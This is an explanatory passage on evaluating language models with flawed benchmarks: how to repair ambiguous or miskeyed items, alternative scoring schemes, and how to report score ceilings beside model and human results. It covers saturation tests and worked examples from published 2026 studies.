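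Rewording works best when the missing detail is a convention. Adding "counting zero as a natural number" or "under United States law" settles the answer without changing what the item tests. The item about Ash is harder to fix. Adding that Ash had dreaded telling their parents about a second failure would make "relieved" the best answer, but the item would then test whether a model notices a stated worry, which is easier than working out how someone might feel.

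The largest recent repair of this kind covers Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143, trying to preserve what each one was meant to test. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and another group of experts chose between the proposals or combined them. They could not settle the remaining 689 questions.

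The table shows four of the models they tested on the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer had changed.

| Model | All, original | All, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
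| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

The repair raised all seven models' scores by 8 to 12 points but left their order the same, except that it separated two that had tied. Gemini's score rose from 40% to 48% with no change to the model, so comparing its old and new scores would falsely suggest progress.

Some of the increase may not come from correcting errors. The team used models' answers to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, so the new answers may lean towards what models tend to say, although experts made the final decisions. The results also show little about ambiguity specifically, because in each of the five subjects the team repaired, about 70% to 97% of the faults in the answers were simply wrong answers.

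### Repairs that add new faults

A repair can fix one fault and introduce another. Balepur and colleagues used their BenchMarker judges to audit 12 benchmarks and then compared some well-known benchmarks with their revised versions.

GoldenSwag is Chizhov and colleagues' filtered version of HellaSwag. The judges found several correct answers in 18% of HellaSwag's items and only 4% of GoldenSwag's, so the filter worked as intended. But the share of items with options that didn't fit the question grammatically rose from 68% to 79%. GoldenSwag may also be easier to answer without reading the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* reports that a small model trained on the options alone got 93% right on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

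The extra distractors in MMLU-Pro more than doubled the rate of distractors that are also correct answers, which make an item harder. They also raised the rate of implausible distractors, which make an item easier, from 7% to 17%. MMLU-Redux, which mainly corrected labels, had about the same rate of writing errors as the original MMLU.

Having a language model rewrite the items isn't reliable either. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, and gave them a list of each item's faults. Between 26% and 32% of the rewritten items had no faults, but 56% to 68% had a new fault.

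The judges are imperfect, so small differences between versions may not be real. The best single judge agreed only moderately with human verdicts on writing errors (kappa = 0.53). Even so, a revised benchmark needs a fresh audit that includes the items nobody meant to change.

### Accepting every defensible answer

If any defensible answer earns the point, an ideal test-taker always gets it. On an item with k options and m defensible answers, a blind guesser's chance of success rises from 1/k to m/k. With four options, that is 50% for two defensible answers, 75% for three and 100% for four.

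Accepting every defensible answer can still make the item more informative. It raises the ideal test-taker's advantage over a blind guesser from 1/m − 1/k to 1 − m/k, which is m times as large. For a two-way tie with four options, the advantage doubles from a quarter of a point to half a point, and the ideal test-taker no longer depends on luck. If all the options are defensible, as they seem to be for Ash, everyone gets the point and the item should be removed.

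This repair needs no new model runs if the models' answers were saved, but it does need an accurate list of defensible answers. India's 2024 medical entrance exam shows how such a list can go wrong. One physics question gave two statements about atoms, and the answer key listed only the first as correct. The testing agency decided to also accept the answer that both were correct, because an older edition of a school textbook supported it.

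The Supreme Court asked three physicists, who found that only the answer in the original key was right. Chandrachud (2024), in *Vanshika Yadav Versus Union of India & Ors*, explains the court's decision to withdraw the second answer. He mentions an earlier ruling that ambiguous questions should be deleted, but concludes that this question was sound and the textbook was out of date. Candidates gained four marks for a right answer and lost one for a wrong answer, so more than 400,000 of them stood to lose five marks each, according to Rediff (2024). Outlook India reported that the number of candidates tied for first place fell from 61 to 17.

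A popular answer is not always defensible, and learning it from an outdated book does not justify it. But two contradictory answers can both be defensible if the question omits a convention. For example, the smallest natural number is 0 or 1, depending on whether the natural numbers are defined to include 0.

### Partial credit and other scoring schemes

Giving partial credit for weaker answers is more useful when the options differ a lot in quality. For Ash, one could divide each option's average rating by the highest, so that "proud" earns 1 point, "relieved" 0.875 and "accomplished" 0.75. A blind guesser would then average 0.875, only 0.125 below a perfect score.

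*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for free-form answers. The benchmark asks models to write as someone from a particular time and place between 1831 and 1930 might have. On 346 of its 866 questions, a judge model compares each answer with real historical passages and with weaker alternatives, and these comparisons place the answer on a scale. To calibrate the scale, the team held out some of the real passages, scored them as if a model had written them, and set their average to 0.90. A model that wrote exactly like the historical sources would therefore average about 90% on these questions, so evaluators still need to state a realistic maximum even with partial credit.

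Other schemes change how the test-taker responds. *Check The Scoreboard* compares six of them with ordinary scoring. The table shows how four of the six would score a four-option question with a two-way tie. The last column shows how far a test-taker who understands the tie would move from a blind guesser's average towards full marks.

| Scheme | Full marks | Ideal test-taker on a tie | Blind guesser | Progress towards full marks |
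|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Elimination scoring | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Answer until correct | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 67% |
| Probability for each option | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Stated confidence | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 9% |

- In elimination scoring, the test-taker crosses out options it thinks are wrong. The score is the share of distractors crossed out, or zero if the key is among them. On a two-way tie, crossing out the two indefensible options earns 2/3 of a point for certain. Crossing out a third earns either 1 point or nothing, which averages less.
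- In answer until correct, the test-taker keeps choosing until it finds the key. With four options, the first attempt is worth 1 point, the second 2/3, the third 1/3 and the last nothing.
- When the test-taker assigns a probability to each option, the score depends on the squared differences from the key (the Brier score, shown here as 1 minus the error). Giving each tied answer 50% earns the same average as ordinary scoring, but without luck.
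- With stated confidence, high confidence earns 3 points for a right answer and loses 6 for a wrong one. Low confidence earns 1 or 0. An ideal test-taker should state low confidence on a tie, so it gets little credit for having understood the item.

None of these schemes gives full marks to a model that recognizes a tie, because they all still score against a single key. They also require new model runs, and their results aren't comparable with old accuracies.

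Elimination scoring, probabilities and answer until correct changed the ranking of models more than rephrasing the prompt did, in a study that used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Answer until correct best matched the ranking from LLM Arena, where users compare models and vote, but it also needed the most computation because it takes several turns. The study didn't separate ambiguous items from clear ones, so the changes may have nothing to do with ties between answers. Llama 3.1 models, for example, tended not to eliminate any options.

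### Asking for all the correct options

A better way to test whether a model recognises a tie is to ask for every correct option and give the point only for the exact set. With four options, a random guess among the 15 possible sets is right only about 7% of the time.

Models score poorly when they must select every correct answer. In *SATA-BENCH*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 27 models on 1,604 questions with at least two correct answers each. The best model, OpenAI's o3, chose the exact set only 41.8% of the time, although 87.5% of the options it chose were correct. Most models chose too few options. When Xu and colleagues told three models how many answers to choose, their average score rose from 33% to 54%, so much of the difficulty was in deciding how many options were good enough.

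The figures would probably be higher on short four-option items, since many of these questions had long texts and up to 15 options. But when an ambiguous benchmark requires exact sets, a test-taker can judge three options correctly and still get nothing because reviewers disagree about a borderline fourth. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding questions on which their three annotators could not agree, which also removed the items where the format would be hardest to apply.

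### Matching a free answer to a reference

Another method, answer matching, removes the answer options, whereas answer pooling adds more rival ones. A model receives only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether that answer means the same as a reference answer. This makes lucky guesses very unlikely.

Matching works well when there is one right answer. On difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition maths questions, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker (0.97 on Scott's π, a measure similar to Cohen's kappa). Multiple-choice results for the same problems had an agreement of only 0.26 with the checker, mostly because the model being tested picked right answers that it couldn't produce by itself. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* also found near-human agreement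 on questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Matching usually cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options.

Scores from free-form answers are not comparable with old multiple-choice scores. On the GPQA Diamond questions suited to free-form answers, accuracy fell by more than 20 points and the ranking of models changed.

More importantly, removing the options can make ambiguity worse. Without them, the answer to "How would Ash feel?" could also be "happy", "grateful" or "vindicated". The study kept only questions specific enough to have one answer without the options, which cut the data by more than half and left a larger share of science and maths. Its results don't cover questions with several right answers. For those, the reference would have to list every right answer. The grading rule must also specify how to score an answer that names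 several possibilities, or models could score well by hedging.

### Does cleaning remove the material that matters?

A reasonable objection to this cleaning is that disputed questions may be the ones a benchmark most needs, and the evidence partly supports it. Zhai and colleagues revised questions only in maths, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and put questions from more subjective fields in the uncertain set when they couldn't verify them. They argue that leaving out a valid question only reduces coverage, while including a flawed one distorts the scores. That is fair for comparing models on the remaining questions, but coverage matters if people use the score to measure knowledge across all fields.

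Cleaning can also leave only the obvious items. In Social IQa, the clear question about what Alex will do after spilling food is much easier than the one about Ash. A version with only questions like Alex's would have a ceiling of 100% but would be a weak test of how well a model understands people.

Keeping the item about Ash with a single key doesn't solve this, because understanding Ash may not raise the score. The subject then stays in the benchmark without really being tested. Ways to test it include accepting several answers, adding better distractors, or asking models to rate each option and comparing their ratings with people's.

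Some people also defend flawed questions because real users write unclear ones. Balepur and colleagues reply that a benchmark meant to test how models handle unclear questions should include the flaws deliberately and record where they are. This seems right, particularly for ambiguity, because the best response to a real user might be to ask what they meant, and a multiple-choice item that accepts only one of two good answers gives no credit for asking.

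Difficulty alone is never a reason to drop an item. An item that strong models miss, or that experts argue about until one of them finds a mistake in the reasoning, should stay.

### When to repair and when to report a ceiling

Estimating a ceiling takes much less work than repairing a benchmark, because a random sample is enough for an estimate but a full repair means finding every faulty item.

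Keeping the original items and reporting a ceiling makes sense while the best models score well below that ceiling, or when the main purpose is to compare new models with old published totals. Repair becomes worthwhile once the best score is within about two standard errors of the ceiling, because a model's remaining mistakes are then hard to tell from the benchmark's faults. If the 200 invented items are a sample, the standard error is 1.9 points, so the threshold is about 81%, which the model at 82% has passed.

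A repair could then proceed in this order:

1. Correct the wrong keys.
2. If an item is ambiguous because it omits a convention or condition, add it. If the models can't be run again, go to the next step instead.
3. If several answers are still defensible but at least half the options are wrong, accept any of the defensible ones.
4. Drop the remaining unclear items from the main score and publish them separately, with the reviewers' reasons.

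The new version needs its own name and a fresh audit. Running a few older models on both versions shows how much of any rise in scores comes from the repair.

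## Reporting the ceiling beside model and human scores

A report on a benchmark that keeps its ambiguous items should give the ceiling next to the scores and explain how the ceiling was estimated. The table lists the details to include, with values for the invented benchmark of 200 items.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | Model 164 of 200 (82%), people 152 on average (76%) |
| Chance floor | 25%, from guessing among four options |
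| Ceiling and its type | Expected ceiling of 85%, for a test-taker that guesses among the defensible answers |
| Range | 82% to 88% for one ideal test-taker, because of luck; 81% to 89% for the ceiling itself if the items are a sample |
| Judges and method | Five people per item who know the subject and gave final verdicts before seeing the key |
| Rule for defensibility | Four of five accept the option, and no rival is better according to four of five |
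| Items concerned | A list of the 46 ambiguous and 4 miskeyed items, with the reviewers' reasons |
| Human test conditions | 30 graduates in the subject, all 200 items, three hours, no internet |
| Timing | Reviewers finished on 1 March; the first model ran on 8 March |

Raw scores come first because they stay valid when someone revises the ceiling. If a second audit raised the ceiling from 85% to 90%, the model's raw score of 82% would stay the same, but its ceiling-adjusted score would fall from 0.95 to 0.88. If the ceiling is itself a range, as with BACE, the report should give both ends. If the items are secret, the report can still include the number of items with one, two, three or four defensible answers.

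### Fixing the ceiling before the models run

The ceiling should be final before anyone sees a model's score, because the choice of rule for accepting options can reverse the conclusion. The model's score of 82% is below the ceiling of 85%, but it would be above the ceiling of 79.5% that results from accepting options with three votes out of five.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 52 papers on how to evaluate AI systems and sets out a reporting framework, which places scoring rules and baselines in the stage before the evaluation runs. The cards collect only what appears in published documents, so they don't record these early commitments. A report should therefore link to a separate dated record of them.

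A checksum is an easy way to make that record. It is a short code calculated from a file, and editing the file changes the code. Pan, Wong and colleagues (2026) give one in *EgoIntent* for the list of test items they fixed before collecting people's answers. An auditor could do the same for the table of defensible answers, publishing the checksum before the first model run and the table afterwards.

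Current reports often leave out much more basic information. Reuel and colleagues checked about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. When several organizations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. Differences of that size could easily hide the 3-point gap between the model and the ceiling in the example.

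### Human scores need their test conditions

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 give no human score and another 28 give one without saying how many people took the test. Only one mentions a time limit.

They then measured how much the test conditions affect human scores, using 960 questions from ten benchmarks. When people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards, they got 66.9% right, and 13 of 20 models did better. When people read the question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, they got 81.0% right, and only six models did better.

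Kang and colleagues recommend the second set of conditions as a standard for comparison but warn against treating the result as a ceiling. Every model correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people got wrong even under these conditions. Some details in large images may have been too small to see on the screen. On V*, a benchmark about such details, people got at most 60.6% right, although the published human score is 98.95%. The two figures come from different samples and answer formats, but a reader who saw only one would be badly misled about how hard V* is for people.

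For a written test, the equivalent details are the time limit, the sources people could consult and the number of people who answered each item. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, also asks developers to describe any important differences between the human and model tests. If there is no human score, it asks for an explanation and another comparison, such as the scores of earlier models.

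### The comparison table

Suppose the model's 164 correct answers consist of 144 on the clear items and 20 on the others, instead of the 134 and 30 in the earlier comparison. People correctly answer 135 of the clear items and 17 of the others.

| Test-taker | 150 clear items | 50 unclear items | All 200 items | Ceiling-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal test-taker, on average | 150 (100%) | 20 (40%) | 170 (85%) | 1.00 |
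| Model | 144 (96%) | 20 (40%) | 164 (82%) | 0.95 |
| People, on average | 135 (90%) | 17 (34%) | 152 (76%) | 0.85 |
| Blind guesser, on average | 37.5 (25%) | 12.5 (25%) | 50 (25%) | 0 |

The model's entire 3-point gap to the ceiling comes from six errors on items with one defensible answer. Ambiguity explains none of the gap, because the model matched the key on exactly as many unclear items as an ideal test-taker would on average. Reporting only that "the model reached 95% of the ceiling" would leave out these errors and give the impression that hardly anything is left to learn from the benchmark.

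Models with the same 95% can make very different numbers of real errors. The model in the earlier comparison also scored 82%, but it missed 16 clear items and made up for them by scoring on 30 unclear ones. A third model could reach 82% by getting all 150 clear items right and scoring on only 14 unclear ones, a slightly unlucky result that about one ideal test-taker in 20 would get. The score on the clear items distinguishes these three models, so it belongs beside the total.

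It also changes the comparison with people. In the earlier example, the model's lead came almost entirely from unclear items. Here, nine of its 12 extra points come from clear items, where it makes six errors and people make 15. This is much better evidence that the model knows more than the people who took the test.

The clear-item score needs its own interval if the items represent a larger set. With 144 of 150 right, the 95% interval is about 92% to 98%.

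### Three published examples

Three reports from 2026 each do part of this well. Athreya and Malladi's *More Accurate, Less Human* tested whether 45 vision models group colours, shapes and objects as people do. *TamilEOT* tested whether models can hear when a Tamil speaker has finished. Pan and colleagues showed models short first-person videos and asked what the person was doing, why, and what would happen next. The models write their own answers and a language model scores them from 0 to 100, so this test isn't multiple choice.

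| Report and task | Floor | Ceiling | Best model | People on the same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athreya and Malladi, odd object out | 39% | 86.3% | 56.2% | Not given |
| *TamilEOT*, finished or not | 63.1% | 97.1% | 86.1% | Not given |
| Pan and colleagues, what happens next | Not given | Not given | 45.5 | 60.8 |

In the odd-object task, a model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The answer key is the choice most people made. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, but Athreya and Malladi set the floor at 39%, the score for always choosing the object in the first position. For a similar task with colours, they set it at 35%. These floors are sensible because several small models chose the same position nearly every time. The paper reports that, with 500 sets of objects, the 95% interval for each score extends at most 4.4 points either way.

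Its ceiling of 86.3% is harder to interpret. Athreya and Malladi describe the figure as the consistency of people's most common choice, but it comes from Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), who measured how often the same person repeated a choice after seeing 16 to 20 other sets. In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, they call it an upper bound because the repeats came so soon. When they looked at differences between people, the ceiling was only about 68%.

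The 68% ceiling fits an answer key chosen by one person. A key chosen by majority vote among many people would raise the ceiling, so readers need to know how many people judged each set, but the paper doesn't give this number. On the adjusted scale, the best model, GPT-5.5, would score 0.36 with a ceiling of 86.3% and 0.59 with a ceiling of 68%.

*TamilEOT* also uses a sensible floor, the 63.1% that a model would get by always answering "finished". It explains that its released labels record whether the sentence is finished, not whether the speaker intends to continue. A speaker may complete one sentence and go straight on to another, so both answers are defensible unless the question specifies which is meant. An earlier set of labels relied on where pauses fell in the transcripts, and a human listener agreed with only 44% of its "not finished" labels.

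The paper gives no range for its ceiling, which is based on 197 clips. If those clips were a simple random sample, the 95% interval would be roughly 94% to 99%, leaving the best model 8 to 13 points to gain instead of the 11 that the paper mentions. The paper's conclusion that label errors aren't the main limit holds at either end of that range. But without a human score on the test clips, we can't tell how many of those points a person would get.

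Pan and colleagues have the best human comparison of the three. Three people answered the same 320 steps as the models. They averaged 70.7 across the three questions, and the best model averaged 53.8. The gap is 16.9 points (95% interval 13.8 to 20.0, allowing for similarities between steps from the same video).

These people also said which questions they could answer. For questions about what happens next, they found a single answer for 38.1% of the steps, several reasonable answers for 32.8%, and no reliable answer for 29.1%. Each question they declined scored zero, and those zeros accounted for most of their lost points. They averaged 60.8 overall but about 86 on the questions they answered. The models had to answer every question, so a model could outscore these people partly by guessing on the questions they declined.

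To separate ambiguity from lack of skill, the paper defines a second comparison that keeps only the steps that at least two of the three people found answerable. This is a good idea, but the paper gives the formulas without the resulting scores. Those scores would still need a ceiling, because some answerable steps have several reasonable continuations. The scoring guide gives 90 to 100 points for a clear match with what actually happened and 45 to 69 for a listed alternative. On a step with two equally likely continuations, an ideal test-taker would therefore average between 67.5 and 84.5.

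### Wording the result

For a model clearly below the ceiling, the report should say how much of the gap is due to errors on clear items:

> Model A scored 70% (140 of 200). A test-taker that understood every item would average 85%, because 50 items have several defensible answers or a wrong key. Model A missed 28 of the 150 clear items, so the other 50 account for very little of its gap to 85%.

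A score near the ceiling calls for more care, because the total alone can't show whether the model still makes mistakes:

> Model B scored 82%. A single test-taker that understood every item would usually score between 82% and 88%. However, Model B missed 6 of the 150 clear items, so it hasn't mastered the benchmark.

If the score is well above the ceiling, the report should give the excess and the explanations that remain open:

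Model C scored 91%, above the expected ceiling of 85%. It matched the key on 34 of the 50 unclear items, while guessing among the defensible answers would match 20 on average. Guessing would produce a result this high about once in 45,000 attempts. The audit may have counted too many answers as defensible, or the model may have learned the question writers' habits or been exposed to the key. Its 148 correct answers on the 150 clear items are better evidence of its knowledge.

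It's best not to call 85% the "maximum" in any of these, since a lucky test-taker can exceed it. "Superhuman" is also risky when the reference is agreement between people. Athreya and Malladi handle this well in a study where models and ten people identified objects from their silhouettes. They measured how much two observers' errors overlapped on the same images, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (complete overlap). Pairs of people averaged 0.489, and the strongest models reached 0.54 to 0.59 when compared with the whole group. But the most typical person scored 0.616 against the other nine, so they conclude that these models are about as consistent with the group as its most typical members.

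### When a benchmark is saturated

Better models may still score measurably above humans on a benchmark that people call saturated because models have reached the human score. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) propose calling a benchmark saturated only when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. The invented benchmark would be stagnated if the top five models all scored about 60%, since its ceiling is 85% and a new kind of model might score higher.

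To apply this to 60 benchmarks, they used the best score any model had achieved on each as its ceiling. This is practical, but unlike an audited ceiling, it can't separate the two cases, because it puts the best model at the ceiling by definition.

Their measure of how closely the top models cluster is

saturation index = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the gap's standard error. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the noise. By default, the formula treats a test of n items as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the comparison. If the best model on the invented benchmark scored 82% and the fifth 76%, the index would be 0.86, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high. Counting all 200 items would make it 0.11, which is low. The default may be reasonable for comparing benchmarks of very different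 sizes, but it's a poor way to decide whether two particular models differ.

Because both models answered the same items, a better test looks only at the items that exactly one of them got right. If the models are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to favor either one. Suppose one model alone is right on six clear items and the other alone is right on three. Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time, so this result isn't enough to rank them. The test should leave out the unclear items, where a lead may come from luck or from the writers' habits.

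The same test gives a simple threshold for saturation. A model with six errors on the clear items can just be distinguished from a perfect one, because a result this one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time. With five errors the probability is about 6%, above the usual 5% cutoff. Once the best models each make five errors or fewer on the clear items, the benchmark can't reliably rank them and can fairly be called saturated. The threshold is five errors for a benchmark of any size, so a larger benchmark can distinguish between models with lower error rates. Five errors are 3.3% of 150 clear items but only 0.8% of 600.

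Published total scores are often too imprecise to rank models, even below the ceiling. In Epoch AI's 2025 tests on GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 scored 84.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84.8% and Grok 4 87.0%, with standard errors of 2.0 to 2.6 points. The 2.5-point gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 3 points if the errors are independent. Comparing the models question by question might separate them, but that requires their answers to each question.

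When a claim is about a method rather than one finished model, variation between training runs also adds noise. *TamilEOT* trained the same model three times with identical settings and got scores up to 0.87 points apart, so it treats any difference below about a point as noise.

A report on a saturated benchmark can say so without naming a winner:

> Models D, E and F each missed at most five of the 150 clear items, so this benchmark can no longer show which of them is best.
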